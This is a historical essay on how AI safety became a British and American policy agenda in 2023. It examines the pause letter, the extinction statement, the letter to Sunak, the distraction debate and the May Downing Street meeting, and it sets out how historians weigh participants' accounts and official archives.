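# How AI safety became a government agenda in 2023: what participants' own records show

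## The events of 2023 and how historians weigh participants' accounts

In 2023 the British and American governments took up AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, as a policy goal. Both already had AI policies, but Britain's had dealt mostly with biased or opaque software and with economic growth, and ministers preferred to leave the subject to existing regulators. Within a year of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the British government had set up a body to test advanced models and hosted an international summit on their dangers, and the American president had ordered the companies that build such models to report their safety tests.

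| Date in 2023 | Event | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| March | Pause letter | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems larger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months |
| March | UK white paper | The government proposed to leave AI to existing regulators |
| April | UK taskforce | Ministers promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce |
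| 24 May | Downing Street meeting | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published one sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| From September | US Senate forums | Senators held closed discussions on AI with company heads, researchers and campaigners |
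| 30 October | US executive order | President Joe Biden required developers of the most powerful systems to report training runs and safety tests |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit | The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |

Most of the British part of this chronology comes from *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The events themselves are not in dispute. It is much harder to establish why they happened and who deserves the credit or blame, because most of the papers in which officials recorded their reasoning are still closed. Much of the available evidence comes from people who took part.

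### Two descriptions of the danger

People who agreed that governments should act on AI disagreed about which dangers should come first. One camp stressed frontier risk, meaning severe danger from the most advanced models, for example if a model helped someone with no laboratory training to make a biological weapon. "Frontier AI" was the British government's term. Seger (2024) records in *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* that, for the summit, the government applied it to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The other camp stressed present harms, the damage that AI systems already do, such as when software that helps decide who gets parole treats one group of prisoners more harshly than another.

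Each description is a frame, meaning that it implies what the problem is and who should act. If the problem is the parole software, then courts, equality regulators and the agency that bought it should act, and they can look at actual cases. If the problem is an unfinished model, the people able to act are its developer and perhaps a team of government testers, and they have to rely partly on forecasts. The choice of frame therefore affects who receives money and invitations.

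A government can work on both AI bias and AI's possible threat to human life. In August 2023, a House of Commons committee published an interim report on AI that listed twelve challenges, with bias first and the possible threat to human life last. The dispute over which frame an official text or event would adopt was about how to rank such concerns.

Before 2023, British AI policy focused mainly on present harms. In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing" than superintelligent machines. In a July 2022 policy paper, ministers asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". The government's 2021 AI strategy did cover frontier dangers, in a section at the end. Historians therefore need to explain how these dangers became the subject of a summit within about two years.

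### How a subject gets onto the agenda

The usual starting point for such questions is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He defined an agenda as the subjects to which officials, and people close to them, "are paying some serious attention at any given time". *What Enables and Constrains the Inclusion of the Social Determinants of Health*, a review of health policy research, repeats this definition. By this definition, a subject can get heavy newspaper coverage without being on the agenda, and it can be on the agenda for years without producing a law.

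Kingdon argued that a problem, a proposal and a political opening, which mostly develop separately, have to come together. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain all three clearly in *Multiple streams analysis*. The problem must have caught policymakers' attention, which moves fast and follows no objective measure of importance. Even a dramatic event may fade unless it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds". The proposal must be ready. Specialists develop proposals slowly, circulating and softening them until they look feasible, affordable and tolerable to the public and to politicians. The political opening may be a new government, a change in the national mood, or a leader with a reason to want this particular policy. When the three coincide, a "window of opportunity" opens, usually briefly. Kingdon called the people who spend time and money joining a favoured proposal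 to a problem during that window policy entrepreneurs.

Kingdon found advocates who already had solutions and were waiting for a problem to attach them to. Common sense suggests the reverse, that governments notice a problem and then look for a solution. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and stay high only once policymakers know that some solution exists.

Britain in 2023 fits the outline fairly well, at least on the surface. ChatGPT, which had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and the two open letters supplied the problem. Sunak, who had become prime minister a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, wanted growth from technology, and the government was looking for a distinctive role outside the European Union. The proposal already existed, since a Lords committee had suggested in 2018 that Britain hold a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019. That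 committee wanted the summit to cover the ethical deployment of AI, which is much closer to present harms, but five years later nearly the same proposal served the other frame. This is consistent with Kingdon's view that solutions often start out attached to different problems. It is unclear whether anyone in Downing Street had the Lords' report in mind. Ritchie and colleagues write only that the company heads who urged a summit on Sunak in May were echoing it.

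The model has limits. Kingdon built it to describe Washington, where power is scattered, and Cairney and Zahariadis concede that it seems less suited to Britain, where one party can dominate Parliament. Scholars also use it loosely. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles citing the framework between 2014 and 2022 and judged that only 334 really applied it. Almost any successful policy can look in hindsight like three streams meeting. Even used loosely, though, the model is helpful as a list of things to look for.

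*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews two additions by later researchers that bear on AI. Some researchers separate the window in which a subject reaches the agenda from a later one in which a government adopts a measure. Sunak's government passed through the first window but, for binding rules on frontier models, never reached the second. Sunak said shortly before the summit that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and he left office in July 2024 without a law on such models. The other addition concerns how an issue is framed. In a 2024 study of the US Congress, Schiff found that lawmakers' attention to AI followed public attention on social media, but only when people were discussing the economics of AI. Discussion of its ethics had no such effect. If that holds more widely, campaigners on present harms could have been very active online in 2023 and still influenced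 few legislators.

Kingdon's account also gives a reason to be wary of anyone's claim to have caused a policy. Many policy entrepreneurs push at once, and each sees mainly their own efforts. Anyone who argued for a summit in May and saw Sunak announce one in June will naturally connect the two, even though others argued for it too.

### Testing a participant's account

A participant record is an account by someone who took part in an event or its preparation. It may be self-published, like a blog post or public diary, or come from a journalist's interview. Historians have long worked with older equivalents such as letters, diaries and memoirs. Marwick, in *The Fundamentals of History*, warns that sources from the period under study are "full of prejudices and errors" because people wrote them for their own purposes, not for later historians. Historians still use them, after asking some fairly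 ordinary questions.

One factor historians weigh is how soon a participant wrote. Someone writing the same evening remembers details they will have forgotten in a month, and doesn't yet know how events will turn out. By 2024, participants knew that the summit had taken place and that the taskforce had become an institute, so anyone recalling the spring of 2023 could arrange their memories to lead to those outcomes. Later accounts also have an advantage, since people sometimes speak more freely after leaving a job. The dates of online material need checking, because a blogger can rewrite a post years later without marking the change, and only a saved copy will reveal it.

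A participant's account is first-hand only for the events its author witnessed. A guest at a summit sees some sessions and hears about the rest from other people. An adviser may sit through a whole meeting but miss the phone call afterwards in which ministers made the decision. For anything the author did not witness, the source is whoever told them, which is why the history department at the University of Essex tells students to ask where the information in a document came from.

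Historians also ask whom the author was writing for, and why. A campaigner writing to donors has a motive to exaggerate the campaign's part, and an official talking to a journalist has a motive to make confused decisions look planned. Statements against the author's own interest, such as an admission of having argued for the losing side, deserve more trust. Marwick also distinguishes "witting" testimony, which the author means to convey, from "unwitting" testimony, which the author reveals without meaning to, such as assumptions, vocabulary, and a sense of who counts as an expert. Unwitting testimony is often more valuable because nobody shaped it for an audience.

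The last question is whether the source is independent of the others. Ten articles that repeat one social media post count as one source. For the May discussion between Sunak and the company heads, Ritchie and colleagues cite a single 2024 press article by the journalist Vincent Manancourt, so their account and the article also count as one source. Ritchie and colleagues and Seger are not quite independent of each other either. GovAI published Ritchie and colleagues' history and co-hosted the roundtable for which Seger compiled the briefing, and Anderljung was lead author of the 2023 paper that the history cites for the meaning of "frontier AI regulation". This hardly matters for a date, but it may matter for what the two works treat as the centre of the story.

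Historians ask these questions of each statement separately, since a careful author can still get a detail wrong. Ritchie and colleagues say in one passage that 27 countries attended Bletchley, and in another they count 29 signatories of its declaration. Seger gives 28 countries and then lists 29 names. One of those names is the European Union, which is not a country, so 28 is correct. The count of 27 probably leaves out the host.

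The value of the evidence also depends on the kind of claim it is used to support. A note written promptly by someone present is good evidence of what people said, and two independent notes that agree are very good evidence. An author's own words are the best evidence of what the author believed, though a public post shows what its author wanted readers to think, which may be slightly different. A participant who did not take a decision is usually a poor witness to what caused it, however honest. Showing a cause requires showing what the decision-makers intended beforehand, what changed, and that they would not have done the same thing anyway.

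The chronology is useful mostly for ruling out causes. The taskforce dates from April, so the Downing Street meeting of 24 May cannot have caused its creation. In June the government announced the summit and appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as the new chair of the taskforce, which was now directed towards safety. The meeting may have contributed to either step, but timing alone cannot show that it did.

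An invented example shows the tests at work. Suppose that an adviser at a charity, as imaginary as the minister in the story, posts two lines on a Thursday evening:

> Told the minister on Tuesday that AI labs need outside testers.
>
> This morning she announced a testing unit. She listened!

The post's opening line is fairly credible, because the adviser was in the room and wrote two days later. The charity's supporters would read the post, so the adviser may have made the conversation sound more one-sided than it was, but that is little reason to doubt that it took place. The department's published list of the minister's meetings could confirm the date but not what was said. A newspaper report quoting the post would not be independent evidence of either.

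Anyone can check the announcement, but "She listened!" is a claim about what the minister was thinking and why she acted, and the adviser did not see her decide. A new unit needs a budget, a name and a press release, and officials rarely produce all of these in two days, so the plan probably existed before the meeting. The minister may even have agreed to the meeting because of the plan. The post is decent evidence that the adviser said what it reports, good evidence that the adviser believed this had mattered (or wanted supporters to believe so), and almost no evidence that it did. The post is also unwitting testimony that people in the adviser's circle saw access to ministers as something to advertise.

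The verdict would change if a Monday draft of the announcement had no testing unit and a Wednesday draft did, because the adviser's claim would then look much stronger. Drafts of the announcement are held in government files.

### When the official files open

British departments must select the records worth keeping and pass them to the National Archives by the time those records are 20 years old. The limit used to be 30 years, and departments phased in the change between 2013 and 2022, as the National Archives' *The public records system* explains. Papers from 2023 are therefore due by the end of 2043. Some will come later, because a file's age is measured from its newest paper, and officials may have kept adding to a summit file for years.

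Not all records will reach the archive. Officials traditionally review paper records after about five years and destroy those they think worthless. Departments can ask to keep records beyond the deadline, usually for up to ten years at a time. Other records reach the archive but stay closed, for instance because their release could damage national security or international relations, or because someone supplied the information in confidence. Files on the weapons potential of AI models, or on whether to invite China to Bletchley, are obvious candidates for closure.

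The National Archives explains that emails and social media posts count as public records, just as paper documents do. Readers can already see the official websites and social media accounts of government bodies in the UK Government Web Archive, so the government's public statements from 2023 are well preserved. However, the Public Records Act does not require anyone to create a record. That duty comes from the Civil Service Code, and a conversation that nobody noted down will leave no file. Companies, charities and universities, where much of the lobbying of 2023 began, keep their papers outside this system.

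Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone may request recorded information from a public authority as soon as it exists, without waiting until 2043. The authority must say whether it holds the information and supply it unless an exemption applies. For the history of a policy, the important exemption is section 35, which covers the making of government policy and communications between ministers. The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, says in its *Section 35* guidance that the exemption is meant to give officials a "safe space" to consider options in private. It applies to a whole class of papers, including routine ones. It can extend to drafts of a speech or press release announcing a new policy, which would include the two imaginary drafts above. Papers about how a policy was developed remain covered after the policy is complete.

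Section 35 is not an absolute exemption, so the department has to weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. The argument for a private space weakens once ministers have decided. The ICO cites a tribunal ruling that illustrates the public interest in disclosing the views lobbyists had promoted, and a case in which a minister's diary had to be examined entry by entry because the exemption did not automatically cover all of it. Background statistics are no longer protected by the policy and ministerial communications exemptions once the decision is made. Even if section 35 does not justify withholding a paper, other exemptions may. The ICO's *Key Questions for Public Authorities* lists several that are likely to be relevant to company correspondence, including personal information, information provided in confidence and commercial interests.

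A central government department can also refuse a request if finding and retrieving the material would take more than 24 hours of work, or £600 at the fixed rate of £25 an hour. The data journalist Miller (2026) notes in *Freedom of Information in the news* that the government had recently suggested cutting this limit. A request for every email about the Bletchley summit would almost certainly exceed it, but a request for the agenda of one meeting on one date, or for a particular letter from a company to a minister, has a reasonable chance of success. Freedom of information requests are therefore useful for confirming that a meeting took place and who attended, but much less useful for recovering the argument inside government that followed.

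In the United States, the public can begin requesting a president's records five years after the administration ends (January 2030 for Biden), and a president may keep some categories, including confidential exchanges with advisers, closed for up to twelve years. The US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so historians of the Senate's closed forums must rely on what the senators chose to publish and what the people in the room have been willing to describe.

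## Three open letters: the pause letter, the extinction statement and the letter to Sunak

An open letter is an unusual participant record because a few people write it, many more sign it, and the organisers publish it to attract attention. The text is good evidence of what its drafters wanted readers to hear when it was published, and the list of names shows who was willing to be publicly associated with it. The letter is much weaker evidence of what any one signatory believed.

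Much of the public argument about AI in 2023 took place through three open letters. The people who drafted the first two, in March and May, worried mainly about frontier risk. Unions, human rights organisations and digital rights campaigners backed the third, which went to Sunak two days before the Bletchley summit. They complained that he had left out the people AI was already harming.

### The pause letter

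The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute (FLI) has campaigned since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale disasters. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories would work out shared safety rules with independent experts, and outsiders would audit those rules.

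The pause letter presents its reasons as four questions. Two concern developments that were close or already under way: machines filling information channels with propaganda, and automation taking people's jobs. The other two concern "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people, and the loss of control over civilisation. The letter also lists measures for governments, including dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, and liability for harm that AI causes. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and "existential" appears only in titles cited in its notes.

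Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They consulted the heads of several AI organisations and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign, so its wording is evidence of what a small group thought.

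The letter is dated 22 March but probably came out about a week later. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from the research institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March. FLI admitted that someone had shared the text on social media while it was still under embargo. FLI had been collecting names privately, so 22 March may be the day it posted the text for invited signatories. The British white paper came out on 29 March, at almost the same time as the letter, so a historian who trusted the printed date could assume that ministers had read the letter before they published their plan.

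Signature counts also vary by date and source. On 31 March the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) put the total at over 50,000 by May, but the institute's counter now stands at 31,810, perhaps because it removed names it could not verify. Newspapers mentioned Elon Musk more than any other signatory. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, his foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor. That is a reason to ask whose interests the letter served, though the institute does not name Musk among the people it consulted on the text. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

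Some of the signatures were fake. PC Gamer, relaying a report by Vice, named Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping as two of the supposed signatories. FLI replied that people had added names "incorrectly and maliciously" before the launch and that it had since tightened its checks, but it vouched only for the names at the top of the list. It also acknowledged that some genuine signatories had hedged and that other people denied signing, but it mentioned no withdrawals. For names further down the list, historians need separate confirmation of the kind Mila's notice provides for Bengio.

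Describing the letter's effects in the same FAQs, FLI pointed out that in the week of publication a campaign group had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases and UNESCO had called on governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. The campaign group can hardly have prepared its complaint in a couple of days, so the timing proves little about the letter's influence. FLI partly conceded this by writing that the momentum went "far beyond" its own efforts. Readers can check its further claim, that UNESCO had used the letter to press member states, against UNESCO's published appeal.

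### The extinction statement

On 30 May the San Francisco-based Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike FLI's letter, it included no specific request.

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that this was deliberate (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He said he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the danger and the remedies, and that a menu of thirty interventions would have diluted the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private.

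The organisers described their purpose slightly differently to each audience. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is about helping experts voice concerns they found difficult to raise. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement for sympathisers, is more political. It was posted on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do most good. There the organisers hoped to move extinction "further into the overton window", the range of ideas the public treats as respectable. These purposes are compatible, but people tend to be most open about strategy with their own side. In Kingdon's terms, the organisers were trying to get a problem accepted without tying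 it to any proposal.

It is less clear who had the idea. The centre's press release names no author. Roose reports that the organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, and that it then reached the big laboratories, where some employees signed. Years later Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee, "I initiated a statement". He would know, but he had a reason to stress his role, and "initiated" may mean anything from suggesting the project to writing the sentence. In the same testimony he put the release of ChatGPT in 2023, although it came out in November 2022, but this slip does little to discredit his memory of his own actions.

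More than 350 people signed at the start. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio, executives from Microsoft and Google, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. It also lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had met Sunak six days earlier. The organisers noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. Those missing included LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio.

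The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, a stricter procedure than FLI used at first. But the list on its website is a poor guide to who had signed by 30 May. It describes two signatories as co-founders of xAI, a company that Musk announced only in July 2023. Either they signed later or the centre updated their job titles, and it is impossible to tell which without a saved copy from May. The press release and that week's newspapers are more reliable.

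Both sets of organisers compared themselves to the scientists who built the atomic bomb. FLI's newsletter of 31 March (Akhil 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*) included an item on the relevance of the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, two appeals of 1945 in which physicists urged the American government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. The Center for AI Safety quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer in its press release. The comparison is what Marwick calls "unwitting" testimony. In it, experts who understand a technology warn the state and the state acts, while people who have lost a job or a loan because of software have no obvious part.

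### The letter to Sunak

The third letter was about those people. Three organisations coordinated it: the TUC, the federation of 48 British trade unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. The TUC's press release of 30 October is nearly identical to the one Cantwell-Corn (2023) published for Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, so they count as one source.

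The writers told Sunak that his summit was a closed event, too concerned with "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. They contrasted these risks with harms people already felt: employers firing people by algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, biometric surveillance and "discredited predictive policing". The letter lists no laws or measures. Its one request was that people with a wide range of expertise, and the communities most exposed to harm, should have an "equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed.

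The signatories included the main American, European and international union federations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a New York research group. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* highlighted two signatories who had advised the British government on AI: Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of its AI Council, and the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence. None of the signatories the organisers advertised was a developer of frontier models.

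Nobody seems to have forged signatures on the letter to Sunak, but the organisers and the press described its signatories loosely. In the first line of their press release, the organisers counted more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners". A few lines later they described them as more than 100 civil society organisations, as did much of the press. That is a larger claim, since individuals had signed too. The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* lists the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, as a signatory, although the organisers had claimed only individuals associated with it. Signing would have been a serious step for a largely publicly funded institute, so a reader who saw only the British Safety Council's version would misunderstand the politics of the letter.

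The letter was fairly careful about exclusion, describing civil society's involvement as "selective and limited", while Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said in the accompanying press release that the government had excluded critical voices. The milder wording is better supported, since AI Now signed the letter and its director still spoke at the summit as a civil society representative (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). A statement that AI Now joined during the summit, *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, also supports the complaint. In it, people who had been invited said that only a small subset of civil society had received invitations.

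The letter came out two days before the summit, almost certainly too late to change the guest list, but it was well publicised. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), an unsigned log that Connected by Data apparently kept, has 49 entries for the week, including the BBC's six and ten o'clock news. The compiler noted that the online pieces mostly drew on the letter and its press release, and at least three entries link to the same news agency story on different websites, so the 49 entries amount to far fewer independent sources. They show that journalists noticed the letter, but Kingdon's definition of an agenda requires that officials notice it.

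### What a signature proves

How much a signature reveals about the signer's views depends partly on what the text asks of them. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the pause letter, which would have required their companies to stop work. Two months later they signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of them. They may well have believed every word of it, but their signatures do not show whether they thought the danger great enough to justify a pause, and their absence from the pause letter does not show that they thought the danger was small.

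The evidence is better for the pause letter, because two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec, asked signatories why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses they could find and to nearly all the early ones with links to MIT, 143 people in total. About a quarter took part. The students received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, mostly in late April and early May 2023.

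Hardly any of these signatories had signed the letter in the hope of a six-month pause, and several doubted that a pause was the right step. Most did not expect the catastrophes that the letter's drafters had in mind. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. James Koppel, by contrast, argued that nobody should build systems beyond GPT-4 if there was even a 1 per cent chance of their wiping out humanity.

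The signatories interviewed about the pause letter had signed mainly to get attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought that regulators, not a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give cautious companies cover to slow down. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The signatories' concerns included job losses, convincing falsehoods, criminals cloning voices to fake kidnappings, and the treatment of the Kenyan workers who moderate content for technology companies. Many of these concerns would also have fit in the letter to Sunak.

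The pause letter is broader than its reputation and includes concerns that its signatories held. Vardi's worry about automation appears in the second of its four questions, and the regulators Winfield wanted are in its list of measures. Many interviewees rejected the demand for a pause and the picture of uncontrollable minds. But the drafters had put several concerns into one document, and people who shared some of them signed it. Newspapers then printed the number of signatures next to the demand for a pause, which made it look as though thousands of experts had endorsed that demand.

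The study was coursework without peer review, and it acknowledges a tiny sample and "unabashed sampling bias". It covered only early signatories, so it offers no evidence about the tens of thousands who signed later, and it gives few counts, which leaves "most" and "several" vague. By late April critics had been attacking the letter for a month, which gave anyone embarrassed by it a reason to emphasise their reservations. But admitting to having signed something unread is also embarrassing, and statements against interest deserve some trust. The study cannot establish what share of signatories believed the text, but a few clear exceptions are enough to refute the assumption that all of them did.

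A union federation's signature records a decision by its officers. The International Trade Union Confederation represents 191 million workers, but its signature on the letter to Sunak is no evidence of what those workers thought about frontier AI. Even the officers may have had only part of the text in mind. In *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023), the British shopworkers' union Usdaw told its members that it had co-signed a letter calling for workers to be represented, which is accurate but gives little idea of the letter's attack on the focus on existential risk.

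A list of signatories also doesn't show when each person signed or what they wrote later. In *The UK AI Summit*, the psychologist and AI critic Marcus says he found the letter to Sunak in his email and signed it around the time governments agreed the Bletchley declaration, after most of the press coverage had begun. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement and is still listed. In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), *AI Safety for Everyone*, she and a colleague reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that most dealt with practical problems in existing kinds of system, such as noisy data or deliberate attacks. They warned that tying the field to existential risk could exclude researchers and provoke resistance to safety measures. This warning is consistent with her signature, since a person can think preventing extinction is a global priority and still think extinction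 is a bad way to represent the field, but the signature shows only the first view.

### The distraction argument

The earliest organised reply to the pause letter came from people its drafters had cited. The first work in the letter's notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. On 31 March its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. A citation lends a text authority, as a signature does, but it doesn't require the consent of the people cited.

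DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the acts of people and companies that deploy automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working practices. The four agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They also traced the letter to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now, in a passage that Axbom (2023) copied out the same day. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege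 that some of us don't have."

This became known as the distraction argument. *Nature* made the same case in a June editorial, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial, objects that people can care about both kinds of risk. Campaigners adopted the argument as a slogan in the week of the summit. The Citizens' *The People's AI Summit* accused large technology companies of wanting to "distract us from the issues of today".

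The organizations under attack denied that addressing future risks conflicted with addressing present harms. On the day of DAIR's statement, FLI wrote that present harms were "deeply concerning" and listed measures against them that it had supported, including the EU's AI Act. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering. The letter to Sunak, from the other camp, similarly said that dealing with current problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones. Both camps therefore said in public that the two aims were compatible, but they disagreed about whether one was crowding out the other in practice.

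Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms, in a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, then rated how much various risks worried them. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried participants more throughout.

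The result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry, but it shows little beyond that. Participants saw a few headlines once, whereas the critics were objecting to months of coverage. More importantly, a survey respondent can be very worried about everything, but a minister cannot put everything first on an agenda, and a department that hires a specialist in biological weapons has less money for one in employment discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, similarly notes that they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Schiff's study of Congress suggests that public concern is not a reliable proxy for these either.

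In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms today. Its first premise is that such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion, allows companies to steer that discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. A second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from those harms.

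They found little support for the four effects. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it may also explain the alarm about extinction. Executives are prominent in policy discussions in most industries, usually because they have money and power, and in tobacco and energy they have tended to play risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They thought the second premise failed too, because attention is not always zero-sum. They cited a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on it still had funding. They accepted that some distraction was possible, for instance where one kind of risk calls for cleaning up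 biased training data and another makes that seem pointless.

One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for FLI, which wrote the pause letter. His affiliation is given on the first page and does not make the reasoning wrong, but it is a reason to check the examples closely. Those about politicians are nearly all American, and Newsom's decisions date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about London in the summer of 2023, where the complaint was strongest. Steady interest in AI ethics also does not rule out some distraction, because interest might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. On the one British case they consider, the authors accept that the summit emphasised existential risk, but reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, as climate summits put warming ahead of habitat loss. This reply assumes the point in dispute, since the union federations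 that wrote to Sunak, which have members in most of the world's countries, thought that dismissal by algorithm was a global problem too.

Scholars on the other side have no better evidence about officials. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that stories about AI risk can narrow the policies that governments consider. It analyses three manifesto-like texts, including DAIR's own research philosophy, so it shows what the writers of those texts assumed, not what any civil servant read or did. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) comes a little closer because it draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. It identifies making trade-offs between priorities as one of their main difficulties, which fits the critics' view that attention is scarce. But the interviewees worked with AI, and officials face different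 trade-offs.

The public record is mixed on whether British officials were distracted from bias and data ethics. Three months after the extinction statement, the Commons committee put bias first among its twelve challenges, so Parliament at least had not forgotten the subject. But in early September the government quietly disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, according to Computer Weekly. Lawrence, who signed the letter to Sunak, had been the board's interim chair. The closure looks like a sign of distraction, since the government shut down a data ethics board while a taskforce on frontier models received £100 million. It might equally have been a routine reorganisation, and a press report is not enough to tell which.

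The claim that talk of extinction distracted ministers from present harms also depends on what they would otherwise have done. The white paper of 29 March left those harms to existing regulators, a decision the government must have made before the pause letter appeared. If the government had no plan for stronger action on algorithmic hiring or predictive policing, talk of extinction could not have displaced one, although it may have made the lack of a plan easier to accept. Testing this would require ministers' diaries and the relevant regulators' budgets and staff numbers from before and after the spring of 2023. A researcher could obtain some of these figures now through narrow freedom of information requests. The advice that officials gave ministers about which risks to put first is in the closed files.

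## The Downing Street meeting of 24 May 2023

On the evening of 24 May 2023, Sunak and Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. The government has published no minutes, so the record consists of a statement the participants issued the same day and interviews, mostly anonymous, given up to three years later. Some journalists have since traced the AI Safety Institute, the testing body Sunak launched that November, to this one conversation.

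### The joint statement

Sunak and the three company heads published a joint text, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). In it Sunak calls AI the defining technology of the time, defends the white paper's approach as "agile" and presents Britain as well placed to lead international talks on safety. The company heads promise to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers had funded a month earlier, partly to improve public services. Only one sentence covers the dangers, and it lists the risks discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The text doesn't mention a summit or officials testing models before release, although according to later accounts both were discussed at the meeting.

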